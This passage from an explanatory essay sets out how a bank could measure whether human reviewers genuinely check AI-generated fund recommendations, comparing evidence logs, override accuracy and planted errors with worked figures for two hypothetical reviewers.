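A bank can measure reviewers' checking in three main ways. It can record which evidence they open, sort their overrides into right and wrong, and plant errors to see who catches them. Suppose two reviewers each handle 500 real recommendations, 40 of which are wrong, and the bank plants another 20 errors for each reviewer.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
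| Opened the fee document | 95% of cases | 60% of cases |
| Overrode real recommendations | 30 | 30 |
| Right overrides | 10 | 25 |
| Wrong overrides | 20 | 5 |
| Caught planted errors | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Both reviewers overrode 6% of the real recommendations, so the override rate does not distinguish between them. The same problem affects one of the EDPS's examples, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time, which is possible whether they reviewed them carefully or not at all.

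Reviewer A looks better in the records of opened documents, although she caught only a quarter of the real mistakes. Like some of the Berlin students who accepted a false diagnosis, she may have looked at the figures without taking them in. Reviewer B may have known which cases needed a closer look. Reviewers can also open a document just so that the log shows they did. The bank could ask them to enter the fee they found, which would be harder to do without reading the document, but they could still copy the fee from the explanation if it appeared there.

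Reviewer B caught 62.5% of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 1% of the right ones, while reviewer A caught 25% and rejected about 4%. An auditor can re-examine all of each reviewer's 30 overrides, but missed mistakes are harder to count because they are among the 470 recommendations each reviewer approved. If the auditor checked 50 approvals from each reviewer, we would expect about three mistakes from reviewer A and one or two from reviewer B, too few to tell them apart.

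Planted errors avoid this problem because the bank knows the right answer in advance. Airports already use the method, with software that adds images of fictional threats to luggage X-rays and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed one. It can work for written material too. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which managers and executives had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. Some were told that an AI tool had written the documents, others that a human or AI colleague had. Across all participants, the stated author made no significant difference.

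For fund recommendations, the bank could plant an error by changing a fund's fee in the system's advice but not in the fee document. A language model should then write reasons for the wrong advice that are as fluent as its usual ones. Otherwise, reviewers could spot the planted cases by their clumsy explanations. If a reviewer approved a planted recommendation, the bank would also have to stop it from reaching a client.

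Twenty planted errors give only a rough measure of how often a reviewer catches mistakes. Reviewer B caught 65% of hers, but her true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 82%, while reviewer A's could be from 11% to 47%. The bank can be fairly confident that B is better at catching this kind of mistake, but it shouldn't calculate anyone's bonus from these figures.

The result also applies only to the kinds of mistakes the bank plants. The control-room students distrusted only the function they had seen fail. Similarly, reviewers who regularly see planted fee errors may check every fee but miss that a client needs her money next year. They may also reject more good advice, so the bank also needs to count how often they wrongly override it.

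Reviewers who know about planted errors will probably check more than they otherwise would, so the results are a poor guide to how they worked before. If the bank keeps the programme going, however, the extra checking is an advantage. A reviewer who knows that some recommendations will be wrong has a reason to keep looking, even when the real system rarely fails. Immediate feedback would also show her errors she had missed and might otherwise never learn about.

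Planted errors could also show how explanations affect professional checking. The bank could hide the explanation in a random half of the planted cases, then compare how often reviewers opened the fee document and how often they caught the error. Neither Chen's study of loan officers nor the experiment with bankers made this comparison. A single firm might struggle to get a clear answer. If 24 reviewers, as at the Chinese lender, each saw 20 planted errors, and the share caught fell from 50% without explanations to 40% with them, the drop would be barely large enough to distinguish from chance.
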